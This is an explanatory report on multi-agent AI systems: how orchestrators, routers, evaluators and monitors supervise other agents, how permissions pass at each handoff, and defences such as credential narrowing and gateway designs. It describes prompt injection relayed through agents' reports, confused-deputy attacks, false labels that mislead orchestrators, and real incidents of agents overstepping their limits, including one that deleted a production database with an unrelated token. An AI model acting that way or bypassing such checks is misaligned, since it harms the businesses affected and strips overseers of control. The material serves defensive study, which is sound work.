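# AI agents that call, evaluate, route and monitor other AI agents, and the risks to human control

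## What are these systems, and why do AI agents now supervise other agents?

An AI agent is a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT or Claude, that runs in a loop. It picks an action, carries it out through software tools such as a file editor or a web browser, reads the result, and picks the next action. A multi-agent system contains two or more agents that can affect what the others do or know. In some of these systems, certain agents supervise the rest by assigning work, grading it, and stopping actions that look dangerous. People used to do those jobs. Human control of such a system depends partly on how well the agents supervise, and on what happens when one of the agents misbehaves.

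### The loop and the harness

A language model on its own only turns text into more text. The ordinary software around it, called the harness, supplies its instructions, tools, memory and permissions. *The New Science of Managing Agents* (Lattimer, Chong and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a model plus a harness.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the steps for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness first assembles a prompt from general instructions, a list of tools, a description of the agent's permissions, and the user's request. It sends the prompt to the model, which returns either a final message for the user or a request to use a tool, for example to list the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool, the harness runs it, adds the output to the end of the prompt, and sends the whole prompt back. The loop stops when the model returns a message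 without a tool request. One user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

Tool output goes into the same prompt as the instructions, so a web page or log file that the agent opens can influence its next action. The prompt also keeps growing, but every model has a context window, which limits how much text it can handle in one call. When a Codex conversation gets too long, the harness replaces the history with a shorter version, and the agent continues from that.

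The harness can also limit the agent by holding an action until a person approves it, or by confining commands to a sandbox, a walled-off part of the computer. But in Codex, as Bolin described it in January 2026, the sandbox covered only the built-in command-line tool, and tools from other suppliers had to enforce their own limits.

### One bug report, six components

A hypothetical company sells invoicing software and has handed routine maintenance to a system of six components. A customer in Auckland reports that invoices created in the morning carry the previous day's date.

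The report goes to the orchestrator, an agent that splits a task, assigns the parts to other agents and combines what they return. It writes two tasks, one to find the cause and one to fix it, and starts a subagent for the first. A subagent is an agent that another agent starts or instructs to do part of a task. This subagent, the researcher, searches the code, opens the server logs, reads a few public web pages about date handling, and reports in one paragraph that the software stamps every invoice with London time. The orchestrator does not see the forty files that the paragraph is based on.

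The second task goes to the router, a component that decides which model or agent receives a request, usually by weighing expected quality against cost. The company can run its coder on a cheap model or an expensive one, and the router picks the cheap one because past records show it does well on small date bugs. The coder receives the task along with permission to edit files. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) treats delegation as both allocating a task and transferring authority and responsibility. The coder edits a file, runs the tests, gets a failure, edits again and reports success.

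Meanwhile, a monitor follows the transcript, the record of the coder's messages, actions and results. A monitor is a model that watches another agent's actions or records and flags or blocks dangerous actions. It allows edits inside the project. Then the coder asks to run a command that would correct all the old invoices in the live customer database, and the monitor blocks it because the bug report included no such request.

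The evaluator, a model that grades another agent's output or performance, compares the finished change with the bug report and gives it eight out of ten. The orchestrator accepts the work based on that grade, which also goes into the records that the router will use next time. The orchestrator then sends a four-line summary to an engineer, who approves the release.

The orchestrator, router, evaluator and monitor, with their rules and records, form the control layer. This layer decides which agents act, what counts as success and what gets stopped. The researcher and the coder do the work. The two groups are less separate than they seem. The evaluator grades what the coder submits, the router relies on past grades, and the engineer learns what happened from one agent's summary of other agents' reports.

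### Pipelines, orchestrators and forums

Several of the names for these arrangements go back to a guide that Anthropic, the company behind Claude, published in December 2024. Willison's *Building effective agents* summarises the guide's patterns, including routing, "orchestrator-workers" and "evaluator-optimizer". In the last of these, one model checks another's work in a loop.

The simplest arrangement is a pipeline, in which the stages run in a fixed order. Anthropic's *Common workflow patterns for AI agents* compares it to an assembly line, where skilled workers make decisions at each station but someone designed the overall flow beforehand. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, gives the example of Moveworks, a help-desk product for company staff that classifies incoming tickets, routes them to the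 right team and resolves common requests such as password resets without a person. In the customer-facing systems the study describes, a router agent typically passes the query and its full context to a specialist, and often only one agent is active at a time, which leaves little room for misunderstanding between agents.

Coding systems usually have an orchestrator that directs workers. Codex and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, both start subagents and collect their results. According to Anthropic's *Run agents in parallel*, Claude Code can split one large change among 5 to 30 subagents, each working on a separate copy of the code. For bigger jobs it offers "dynamic workflows", in which a script holds the plan and subagents check one another's findings. In *Orchestrating a One-Person Software Factory*, the independent developer Oskar Groth (2026) describes a similar set-up made of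 Codex conversations. Each project has one orchestrator, which is strictly forbidden to build anything itself. It opens a separate conversation for each bug or feature and coordinates them.

Other systems let any agent talk directly to any other. Claude Code's experimental "agent teams" still have a lead, but teammates can message each other without going through it. In the AI Village, a public experiment by the research group AI Digest, all 27 agents share a group chat and work eight hours a day on goals such as running a merchandise shop or a charity fundraiser. Kozobarich explains in *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* that each agent must condense what it has done into a memory file after 40 actions, and starts its next session from that file.

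Reid and colleagues consulted companies in mid-2026 and found that deliberate coordination between agents was rare outside coding. Most organisations had several agents that interacted, if at all, through a shared document or calendar. Evidence about multi-agent systems therefore comes disproportionately from software work and experiments.

### What "machine society" claims

Some writers now call such groups societies. Kozobarich uses the word for the AI Village, and the newsletter post *The Age of Machine Societies Has Begun* applied it to Moltbook, a forum on which more than 770,000 agents posted and voted while humans could only watch. Moltbook is an odd example, because a crowd of posters has little division of labour. The word is more useful for groups in which agents hold different roles, some can instruct others, and some check the others' work.

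Researchers have deliberately built such systems. *MiniCorp* (2026) simulates a firm in which the roles exist before any task does, and each agent keeps one role for the whole run. An ordinary orchestrator, by contrast, discards its subagents when the job ends. Every role sees the same business data, but each may propose a different kind of decision. *Artificial Organisations* (2026) describes seven agents that also differ in what they may read. One drafts documents, and later agents check the facts and whether the argument is complete.

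Software enforces the roles in both of those designs. An agent's authority may matter much less when it exists only as an instruction. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports on swarms of agents that had twelve hours to build a fantasy game. Some swarms could form teams as they liked, some had prescribed roles, and some had a designated chief executive whose assignments the other agents were told to accept. The choice of structure made little difference, and the games were bad under all three.

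The phrase does not imply that agents have feelings, loyalties or interests in common. When Reid and colleagues write that an agent "plans", they mean that it produces output people would associate with planning. In *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles*, Xian, Gabison and colleagues (2025) compare an agent system with a commercial firm and find that the two handle similar functions through different mechanisms. Management sets a firm's goals, while a user or provider sets the agents' goals. Agent systems use a reward function where firms use contracts and pay.

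The comparison with a workplace is weakest for checking, which is where it matters most for safety. As Reid and colleagues point out, dismissal and legal liability deter employees but not an agent that may exist only for one task. Agents built on the same or similar models also tend to make the same mistakes, according to Lattimer and colleagues, and to agree with what they are told even when it is wrong. If the coder and the evaluator in the invoicing example run on the same model, the evaluator may well miss the coder's error. This would be a correlated failure, in which several components fail on the same case because they share a model, an input or a blind spot. However, operators can rewind an agent, replay it or fork it to try an alternative, which no manager can do with an employee.

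### Why people build them this way

One reason agents delegate work is to keep their context windows uncluttered. OpenAI's *Subagents* explains to Codex users that when logs, search results and failed attempts fill a conversation, the original requirements get buried and the model becomes less reliable. A subagent can read the logs and search results in its own context and return a summary. Splitting the work also saves time when the parts are independent. OpenAI recommends parallel agents for reading and testing, but advises more caution when several agents edit code at once, because their edits can conflict.

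An orchestrator can save money by giving a quick scan to a small, cheap model and keeping a stronger one for difficult reasoning. But every subagent makes its own model calls and does its own tool work, which increases the total number of tokens, the word fragments providers use to measure and charge for text.

Agents supervise each other mainly because they produce more work than people can review. Before Groth had orchestrators, Groth was the only link between the agents, copying bug reports from a support conversation into a coding one. Within two weeks of the switch, the agents had made more changes to one of Groth's apps than Groth had in five years, and the human was still the bottleneck. At a large company, agents produce far more than anyone could read. OpenAI's internal monitor went through tens of millions of coding transcripts in five months and raised about 1,000 moderate-severity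 alerts for people to review, IT Brief UK reported. Asking a person to approve each step does not solve the problem either, since users accept 93% of the permission prompts in Claude Code, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*.

OpenAI uses a second agent, rather than the agent doing the work, to judge which actions need approval. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) explain why in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*. Training optimises the main agent to finish the user's task, which creates pressure to treat an approval step as an obstacle. The reviewer only decides whether a proposed action should run, and engineers can test and improve that decision separately. In their illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions, 720 would have interrupted a person under the old rules, compared with three with the reviewer in place.

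### Forty-five agents search for security flaws

Anthropic's August 2026 study contains a good test of whether agents also do better work in groups. The researchers gave 45 agents the same prompt and a virtual machine each, and set them to find vulnerabilities in 15 open-source software projects. The agents had a shared forum and instructions to review each other's findings. A separate arbiter agent made the final decision on whether each submission was new and valid. For comparison, the researchers ran the standard method, in which independent agents each search an assigned part of the code.

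With the model Claude Mythos Preview, the coordinating agents found 266 vulnerabilities and the independent agents found 21. The coordinating agents used more tokens, 27 million compared with 6.5 million, but they still found more vulnerabilities per million tokens, about ten compared with about three.

Much of that lead comes from where the agents looked. The independent agents were told to concentrate on each project's core directories, while the coordinating agents could look wherever flaws seemed easiest to find, and roughly half of the flaws they found were outside the core. Anthropic judged the two methods comparable in tokens per flaw when counting only the core code. The experiment therefore does not show how much of the lead came from coordination and how much from the freedom to choose targets.

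Coordination probably still has some benefit. The coordinating agents built their own tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw. But the two methods had only 12 vulnerabilities in common, so the large coordinating group missed nine of the 21 that the independent agents found. Anthropic calls the methods complementary, which seems right. The choice of model also mattered, since a coordinating group using another Claude model, Opus 4.8, found 41 vulnerabilities. The first group's total depends on the decisions of the arbiter, itself an agent, so a supervising agent helped produce the number that measures the benefit.

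The task also suited a group unusually well, because one agent missing a flaw doesn't harm the others' work. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four group arrangements across 260 configurations, holding tools, prompts and computing budget equal. The arrangements were independent agents whose results are pooled at the end, agents under an orchestrator, agents that exchange messages directly, and a mixture. At best, a group under an orchestrator performed 80.8% better than a single agent, on financial analysis that divides neatly into parts. At worst, a group performed 70% worse, on planning tasks in which each step depends on the one before. Extra agents tended to hurt performance once a single agent could solve more than about 45% of a task set.

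*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) found that one agent matched or beat five multi-agent designs on two sets of questions that require linking several facts. The tests used three families of models and gave each system the same budget of reasoning tokens. The multi-agent systems did better only when the single agent could no longer make good use of its context. These results suggest that many of the reported gains from multi-agent systems come from using more computation.

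By contrast, a newer result favours groups. On 23 of the hardest problems in a set of research-level mathematics questions, Lattimer and colleagues got 35% right (about 8) with independent agents, 57% (about 13) with a team of four, and 78% (about 18) with a phased organisation that explores alternatives to the first idea and has a team check each promising answer. All three used the model GPT-6.1 Sol. The sample is small, but the gain is large, and it came from an arrangement that includes checking. Groups of agents can therefore perform better, though this depends heavily on the task. Even where groups bring no gain, there is a case for supervising agents by machine, because a single agent can also act far faster than a person can read.

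### Four ways an agent goes wrong

Anthropic's engineers list four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action. In the invoicing example, the coder could run the same command against the live customer database for any of these reasons.

The first is an honest error. The coder mistakes the live database for a test copy and doesn't recognize how far the damage will spread.

An overeager agent, by contrast, understands the user's aim but goes beyond what the user would allow. The coder, trying to help, rewrites old invoices that nobody mentioned. Anthropic's internal incident log includes real cases. One agent, asked to clean up old branches (parallel versions of a codebase), started deleting those on the shared server. Another hit a login error and looked for other credentials without asking. In *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business*, Aquino (2026) describes an agent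 that ran into a credential problem on April 24 while doing a routine job for PocketOS, a platform for car rental firms. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, using an access token from a file unrelated to its task. The company lost its production database and the backups, and was still restoring service thirty hours later.

In prompt injection, an outsider places text in material an agent reads so that the agent takes it as an instruction. The customer's bug report could contain such text, and so could any web page the researcher opens. An instruction planted in a web page might then reach the coder in the researcher's summary.

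Last, the agent may have a goal that neither its user nor an attacker gave it. When Anthropic introduced its automated permission checks, it wrote that it was not seeing this in practice, though it tests every model for it before release.

A monitor that blocks the database command stops the damage in all four cases, and Anthropic treats that as the common defence. The causes still need to be distinguished because they create different problems for the rest of the control layer. A second agent can catch an honest mistake if it does not share the misunderstanding. Overeagerness is likely to recur in every copy of the same model. A planted instruction can pass from one agent to the next in ordinary reports. An overeager agent may bypass a check it runs into, while an agent with a goal of its own would have a reason to weaken the checks in advance.

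## What happens to permission when one agent delegates to another?

In the invoicing example, the coder tried to correct old invoices in the live customer database, and the monitor blocked the command. The command could have worked only if the coder already had access to that database, which it did not need to fix the date bug. Delegation often gives agents access they do not need.

### From instruction to report

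Delegation begins when the orchestrator writes an instruction in ordinary language. The harness starts a subagent and places the instruction in its prompt. It also gives the subagent tools and credentials (the passwords, keys or tokens that other software accepts as proof of permission). When the subagent finishes, the harness returns the subagent's report to the orchestrator as text.

The orchestrator can drop limits on a task when it writes the instruction. Suppose the company has told it never to change an invoice that a customer has already received. If the orchestrator leaves this out when it condenses the job into two sentences, the coder will work without that rule. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes how context shrinks at each handoff, until a subagent calls a tool with a credential that identifies the software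 but not the user. The database can then confirm that a request came from the company's maintenance system, but not that any person wanted the change.

Credentials tend to carry too much authority. In *Delegation Without Trust*, Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) describe a common practice in which the main agent holds one broad bearer credential, which works for whoever has it, and passes it unchanged to every subagent and tool. The model itself then decides which actions are allowed. They ran a test scenario in LangGraph, a widely used framework for building agents, and inspected the code of two other frameworks, CrewAI and AutoGen. By default, none of the three limited what a subagent could do with the authority it received.

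An agent's authority can also outlast its purpose. A token may still work after the task is over. Surapani and colleagues point out that a call may be wrong as the fiftieth step even if it made sense as the first. Reid and colleagues warn of orphaned subagents, which keep running after an operator has shut down the agent that supervised them.

### The orchestrator in the user's place

Developers train language models to take tasks from a user, but generally don't train them to question whether that user has the authority to ask. A subagent receives the orchestrator's instruction where the user's request would normally appear. If the orchestrator decides by itself that the old invoices need correcting and tells the coder to do it, the task looks fully authorised both to the coder and to a monitor that reads only the coder's transcript, although no person approved it.

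Claude Code's auto mode, which uses a model to approve or block actions in the user's place, checks permission at both ends of a handoff. The outgoing check runs before the subagent starts, when it is still clear that the orchestrator chose the task. The checking model can compare the task with the user's actual messages and refuse the delegation. It is instructed to treat anything the agent chose for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise.

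The check on return is for cases where a subagent started with a legitimate task and then read a planted instruction while working on it. The model reviews everything the subagent did. If something looks wrong, the harness puts a security warning in front of the subagent's report, but the orchestrator still receives the report.

Anthropic does not explain why this check only warns. A likely reason is that blocking achieves less at that stage, because the subagent's riskier actions have already gone through the same approval process, and any that the orchestrator takes because of the report will go through it too. Discarding the report would also waste good work whenever the alarm was false. However, a warning leaves the decision to the orchestrator, which is reading the suspect text at the same time. The check also looks at what the subagent did, so it would probably miss a subagent that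 behaved normally but copied a planted instruction into its report.

### The confused deputy

Norm Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy* gave this kind of security failure its name. A confused deputy is a program that has more authority than whoever is asking it for something, and wrongly uses that authority on their behalf. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) gives the example of an employee who asks an agent to show everyone's salaries. The employee has no access to the personnel database, but the agent does, for its administrative work. If the agent answers, it uses its own access to show the employee data they aren't allowed to see. Checking identities doesn't prevent this, because the employee and the agent are both who they claim to be.

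When agents delegate to each other, the deputy can be another agent. *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (2026) describes an attack in which a compromised agent with few permissions sends a forged message to an agent with more, which then carries out an action the first agent isn't permitted to take. According to Reid and colleagues, an agent that lacks a permission might also start a new agent that has it, if the system lets agents create subagents.

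Surapani and colleagues trace one such failure through a whole system. A user asks an orchestrator to summarise the invoices in an inbox. One email contains text asking for a payment. The orchestrator passes the payment request to a finance subagent without mentioning that the user only gave permission to read. The payment service receives a valid credential and pays, with no way to detect that the request came from the email and not from the user.

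### Passing on less

The standard remedy is to reduce authority at every handoff. A subagent should receive no more than the overlap between what its parent may do and what the task needs:

subagent's authority ⊆ parent's authority ∩ task's needs

*Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) proves that if each agent's permissions are a subset of its parent's, the last agent in a chain can do no more than the first. But that condition alone would let every agent pass on all its permissions, so they only shrink if something also limits them to what the task requires.

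Suppose the invoicing company's maintenance account can edit all the company's code, read server logs, change the live database and email customers. The company gives the bug report to the orchestrator, which assigns the fix to the coder. The coder then starts a tester to reproduce the fault.

| Delegation | Without narrowing | With narrowing |
|---|---|---|
| Company to orchestrator | Edit all code, read logs, change the live database, email customers | Read and edit invoicing code, run tests, read logs |
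| Orchestrator to coder | The same | Read and edit invoicing code, run tests |
| Coder to tester | The same | Read invoicing code, run tests |

If permissions aren't narrowed, an instruction hidden in a file that the tester opens could lead to an email to every customer. Narrowing keeps the tester from reaching the email system, though the tester can still report false results. It also blocks the coder's attempt to change old invoices, whether or not the monitor notices.

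Both the tester's need and the coder's own access matter here. The tester could reasonably need real invoices as test data, so a rule based only on need would give it access to the customer database. But the coder has no database access to pass on, so the tester would have to ask someone who does.

Dantuluri and Sundi measured the difference in 2,000 simulated delegations, in an environment with 8,100 possible actions. A compromised subagent with the usual bearer credential could reach all 8,100. When separate software issued a narrower credential at each handoff, it could reach an average of 1.5. Much of this gap was built into the experiment, because the software was designed to allow only the delegated task. The more useful point is that adding systems to a company increases what a subagent can reach only if its credential is unrestricted. Both authors work for VotalAI, which sells a product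 based on the same principles.

Permissions have to be narrowed outside the models, because a model that an attacker has misled can't be relied on to restrict its own subagents. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes CapScope, a design that sets a ceiling on permissions for the whole task, gives each agent its own permissions below that ceiling, and checks every tool call against them. In *AGENTCAP* (2026), each agent signs the permissions it passes on. Software then works back from the last agent to the original grant, checking each signature and that no step widened the permissions. If anyone has withdrawn permission at any point in the chain, the action fails.

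Deciding which permissions a task needs is harder. Tomašev and colleagues want permissions detailed enough to specify limits such as read-only access to certain rows of a database. But a user who writes "triage these tickets" has stated a goal, which someone or something must turn into a list of permitted actions. If a model does this, an attacker can try to influence the list. Surapani and colleagues regard translating the goal into permissions as the unsolved part of the problem.

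### "Bounded Agents"

Narrowing permissions also doesn't prevent harmful combinations of them. An agent allowed to read confidential files and send email can leak the files without exceeding either permission. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) proposes a design that covers combinations as well as single permissions.

When a session starts, software outside the models creates a signed record of what the session may do. It lists the permitted resources (R), types of action (A) and classes of data (D), together with forbidden combinations of actions (X). At each handoff, the software merges the parent's record with the one for the subagent's role:

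(R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂)

The subagent keeps only the resources, actions and data that appear in both records, and inherits the prohibitions from both. The session also has a budget that limits things like irreversible actions and the depth of delegation. Whatever the parent has already used counts against the subagent's budget, so an agent can't reset the budget by delegating.

Every tool call goes through a gateway that applies six checks:

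1. The agent has a verified identity and a place in the chain of delegation.
2. The action is within its permissions and budget, and does not complete a forbidden combination.
3. The action belongs to this particular task and session.
4. A high-impact action has a single-use approval for exactly that action.
5. The system can record the action before it runs.
6. The action fits the purpose declared at the start of the session.

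If any check fails, the gateway blocks the action.

Muruaga proves that a subagent's potential damage never exceeds its parent's, as long as the software tracks the budget along the whole chain and scores each resource's potential damage consistently. This limit can stay the same from one level to the next, so a deeper chain isn't automatically safer. Muruaga also proves that no series of permitted actions can produce a prohibited outcome. This holds only if the list of forbidden combinations covers every such outcome and stays fixed during the session, and the gateway processes actions one at a time.

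The design's protection depends heavily on that list being complete. With the full list, the design stopped all 544 data-stealing attacks in InjecAgent, a public benchmark. When Muruaga removed a single pair of actions from the list, 39.9% of the attacks succeeded.

Muruaga also tested agents on the assumption that an attacker already controlled the model. After the agent's first legitimate tool call, the test inserted the attacker's call directly. The test covered 609 pairings of a user's task with an attack, across four settings, including banking and travel. Data theft succeeded in 75% to 100% of cases without the design, depending on the setting and method, and in none with it. The success rate fell from 38.6% to 4.0% for destructive attacks, and from 90.5% to 12.1% for attacks that manipulated things like calendars and scheduled payments. Of the 18 attacks that still worked, 14 used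 the same type of action as the user's task, and four used a combination missing from the list.

Across 949 pairings, the protection reduced the share of users' tasks that the agents completed by 13.9 percentage points under strict enforcement. The reduction was 8.6 points when a simulated person could approve high-impact actions.

These results are good evidence that the gateway can contain a compromised model. The evidence about delegation is more limited, because only 99 of the 3,154 test cases were delegation chains, which were two to eight levels deep. All 99 came out as expected, but this mainly shows that the software follows its rules.

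The design also does little to prevent harmful actions that an agent has permission to take. In InjecAgent, 60.4% of attacks aimed at direct harm still succeeded. A coder with permission to edit invoicing code could also put a flaw in it. An attacker can also read data in one session and send it out in another, because the gateway keeps a separate history for each session.

### What MCP and A2A check

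A company can enforce these rules inside its own system, but its agents may also use tools and agents that other organisations run. Two open protocols set the format for requests to them. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects agents to tools, and Agent2Agent (A2A) lets one agent ask another to do a task.

The main protection in the Model Context Protocol (MCP) is that each access token works for only one server. MCP's *Authorization* (2026) requires a server to check that a token was issued for it, and forbids it to accept or pass on any other token. A token for the calendar server therefore can't give access to the payroll server. But authorisation is optional in MCP, and the rules cover only connections over the web.

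Other claims in MCP rest on trust. According to the Model Context Protocol change log, the program making a request should state its name and version, but it writes that label itself. Tools can also carry labels such as "read-only", which the Model Context Protocol blog calls hints, warning that a dishonest server could label a tool read-only and delete files anyway. Dantuluri and Sundi found that MCP neither narrows permissions at each handoff nor records who delegated to whom. The July 2026 revision made it easier to verify which authority had issued a permission, but according to *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026), it introduced no fundamentally new concepts.

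In A2A, each agent publishes a card listing its skills, its address and the login it requires. The owner can sign the card and the client can verify the signature, but both steps are optional, according to AG2's *Card Signing*. A valid signature shows that nobody has altered the card since the key's owner signed it. Ghumare (2026) points out in *A2A v1.0* that the client must still decide whether to trust that owner.

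A2A also lets an agent pause a task to ask for authority it lacks. If the invoicing agents used A2A, the tester could ask for real invoices this way. Its request could pass up through the coder and then the orchestrator, pausing each one's task, until it reached a person who could decide. The protocol does not define what the person's approval covers, how long it lasts or how to withdraw it.

A2A requests also have no field that names the operation. The receiving agent works out what to do from free text, so security software inspecting the request has no named operation to check against a list of permitted ones. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), a post from an open-source project that builds identity tools for agents, proposes that the requesting agent declare the operation in advance. The declaration could only reduce that agent's existing permissions, because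 otherwise an agent could gain authority by claiming it.

### Tracing an action to a person

Suppose the monitor had missed the coder's command. The database log might show only that the maintenance account had changed the invoices. To find out who authorised this, an investigator would need several more records, most of which Surapani and colleagues include in their list of what to log:

- the tool call, with the agent that made it, its inputs and its result
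- the original request, and the instruction that each agent received
- the chain of delegation and each agent's permissions at the time of the call
- the decision of every check, including any approval by a person

The investigator also needs to connect these records. A2A's documentation recommends sending a tracing identifier with each request so that logs from different agents can be matched. Ghumare writes that, in practice, a request may pass through several layers of software that each keep separate logs. Surapani and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and Strata in which only 28% of organisations could trace agents' actions to a responsible person across all their environments.

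The records are of little use if an agent can rewrite them. In Muruaga's design, every entry includes a digital fingerprint of the entry before it, so changing or removing an entry in the middle creates a visible mismatch. Someone could still delete the latest entries without creating a mismatch, unless the storage prevents deletion or the system regularly publishes the newest fingerprint elsewhere.

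Even a complete, signed trail shows only whose key was used to approve a task, not whether that person understood and intended everything the agents did as a result. An engineer who approved "fix the invoice dates" may have been thinking only of future invoices. To find out, the system would have to ask about the old invoices before changing them.

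## How do orchestrators and routers choose an agent, and what misleads them?

An agent that receives a task also receives the permissions that go with it, so the choice of agent affects safety as well as price. In the invoicing example, the router chose the cheap coder based on its past records. If those records had been wrong, the router would have given the job and the right to edit the code to an agent that couldn't do the work.

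### Quality minus cost

A common kind of router estimates how good each candidate's answer will be and subtracts a penalty for what it will cost. Dekoninck, Baader and Vechev (2024), in *A Unified Approach to Routing and Cascading for LLMs*, write the score as

score = estimated quality − λ × estimated cost

The router picks the candidate with the highest score. The weight λ sets how much quality the operator will give up to save one unit of cost. Dekoninck and colleagues prove that, with the right λ and a rule for breaking ties, this method achieves the highest expected quality possible within a fixed budget. The proof takes the quality estimates as given, and the method fails when they are inaccurate.

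Suppose the cheap coder fixes 80% of such bugs correctly and costs 1 unit per job, while a stronger coder fixes 92% and costs 10. The company sets λ at 0.01.

| Candidate | Estimated quality | Cost | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap coder | 0.80 | 1 | 0.79 |
| Strong coder | 0.92 | 10 | 0.82 |
| Cheap coder, overstated by 0.06 | 0.86 | 1 | 0.85 |

With accurate estimates, the strong coder scores 0.03 higher, so overstating the cheap coder's quality by more than that makes the router choose the cheap coder instead. The company then gets 12 more failed fixes per hundred, while its bill falls by 90% and the router appears to be working properly. The overstatement could come from a lucky run of easy bugs, records that predate a change in the software, or an evaluator that grades too generously.

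An accurate average can mislead too. Elbakoury, Shah and Sharma (2026), in *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction*, imagine an expensive model that is always right and a cheap one that is right 99% of the time. The cheap model's errors are all on one type of question about drug interactions, which it always gets wrong. A router that sends everything to the cheap model would meet a 99% quality target but give a wrong answer to every patient who asks that type of question. The paper suggests setting a separate quality floor for each kind of request, or a fixed rule that sends critical kinds to the strong model.

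The router also has to tell easy requests from hard ones. Elbakoury and colleagues describe a case where the cheap model is right 90% of the time, the expensive one is right 99% of the time, and nothing about a request shows whether it is easy or hard. The router's estimates are correct on average, but to reach 98% accuracy overall it must send about 89% of requests to the expensive model. Even if that model costs 25 times as much, routing saves only about a tenth of the cost of using it for every request.

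### Trained routers, cascades and descriptions

A trained router makes its prediction before any candidate answers. The one in *LLM Router* (2026) passes the request through a language model and uses that model's internal activity to predict each candidate's chance of being correct. This adds less than 1% to cost and delay. *R2-Router* (2026) also sets a budget for the selected model, because the same model can do better with a larger one. *LatentRouter* (2026) extends the quality-minus-cost score to models that handle images as well as text.

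Some routers keep learning while in use. *Reward-Based Online LLM Routing via NeuralUCB* (2026) points out that such a router normally gets feedback only on the model it chose. If it underrates an agent, it may never collect the evidence to correct the mistake unless it sometimes tries agents that look worse. Overrating an agent is more likely to be corrected, because the router keeps receiving grades for that agent's results, but only if those grades are accurate.

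A cascade starts with a cheap model and calls a stronger one only when confidence is low or the first answer looks inadequate (*RouteJudge*, 2026). It can therefore judge an actual answer instead of predicting one, but it can be misled by a wrong answer that looks good. For example, if the cheap model writes a weak test, passes it and confidently reports success, the cascade stops there. Dekoninck and colleagues combined routing and cascading so that the system can move to any other model after each answer, which improved results by up to 14% on a benchmark of real software bugs.

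An orchestrator often chooses which agent to call by reading a free-text description of each one, without any numerical estimate. The orchestrator in the mining control room described in *Autonomous intelligence for mining productivity* (2026) works this way. According to *Knowledge Base-Aware Orchestration* (2025), Google's Agent Development Kit and Amazon's Multi-Agent Orchestrator support the same approach, which goes wrong when descriptions are vague or overlap. If one agent "handles billing" and another "fixes invoices", the orchestrator has little basis for choosing between them. The description also usually comes from the agent's developer, who may have an interest in making the agent sound capable.

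It is unclear how many companies use any of these methods. Elbakoury and colleagues write that most production systems still send every request to one fixed model.

### What orchestrators know about their peers

Early routing systems such as FrugalGPT and RouteLLM put a separate, trained router in front of the models. Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how well agents choose without one in *DecisionBench*. They gave 11 models from seven companies a tool for handing parts of a task to one another. They had already measured each model's success rate on seven skills, such as retrieving information and doing calculations, so they could check whether the orchestrator picked the peer with the best record on the relevant skill for each handoff.

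| What the orchestrator could see | Handoffs to the best-suited peer |
|---|---|
| Names only | 14.2% |
| Profiles based on vendors' claims and public leaderboards, in its prompt and on request | 7.5% |
| Profiles based on measured results, in its prompt and on request | 20.8% |
| Profiles based on measured results, on request only | 29.5% |

Choosing at random among ten peers would succeed about 10% of the time, so the profiles based on public claims were no better than chance. Measured results helped, especially when the orchestrator had to look them up, but even the best arrangement missed the best-suited peer seven times in ten. Gao and colleagues suspect that a ready-made list encourages agents to react to familiar names instead of reading the profiles. Each percentage is based on only 122 to 339 handoffs.

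Better choices did not improve the final results. One likely reason is that the agents rarely delegated, at most about four times in ten tasks. By an optimistic estimate, always handing the task to the best-suited peer would have raised scores by 15 to 31 percentage points.

Some orchestrators also favoured models from their own maker. GPT-5.5 chose other OpenAI models 3.65 times as often as expected by chance, though this figure is based on only 52 handoffs. Anthropic's models showed no such preference, and Gemini 3.1 Pro chose Google's models less often than expected by chance. If a maker's name affects which agent gets the work, a false name could send work to the wrong agent.

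### One dangerous subagent among four

In *Trust the Brand, Lose Control*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested this with a benchmark called TrustFork. The orchestrator has four subagents and can change files only through them. One subagent secretly aims to ignore danger, pursue an attacker's goal or gain control over the task. The other three serve the user. Each subagent has a label that may give its model, its tier (top-end or economy) or whether it belongs to the orchestrator's model family. The experimenters keep the labels true in some tasks, hide them in some, and swap or reverse them in others.

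The 1,890 tasks consist of 63 versions of each of 30 scenarios, which include malicious add-ons and web pages with planted instructions. The versions differ in the labels, the risky goal, the models behind the subagents, and whether the orchestrator must consult at least one subagent, exactly two or all four. Mao and colleagues ran the tasks on 16 systems, built from eight orchestrating models and three harnesses (OpenCode, OpenClaw and Pi). Of 30,240 runs, 27,826 were valid, meaning that the orchestrator consulted the required number of subagents.

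In one run, a user asked the orchestrator to free up disk space with an installed cleaning tool that was in fact destructive. The reversed labels made a subagent from another company appear to belong to the orchestrator's family. The orchestrator let that subagent run the tool, while the real family member only inspected the script. A third subagent checked the result after the deletion, and the orchestrator reported success.

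The orchestrator still adopted the risky response, or let it determine what was done, in 72.0% of cases where evidence from another subagent contradicted that response. Mao and colleagues call this captured authority. The figure is an average over the 16 systems, whose rates ranged from 48% to 100%.

False labels made the risky subagent more influential. With the family labels reversed, the orchestrator in the eight OpenCode systems obtained the risky response in 74.6% of tasks, up from 25.9%. The effect was smaller at execution, the stage where damage happens. The risky response governed execution in 25.3% of tasks, up from 18.1%. Swapping the model names also raised adoption, from 56.2% to 70.8%.

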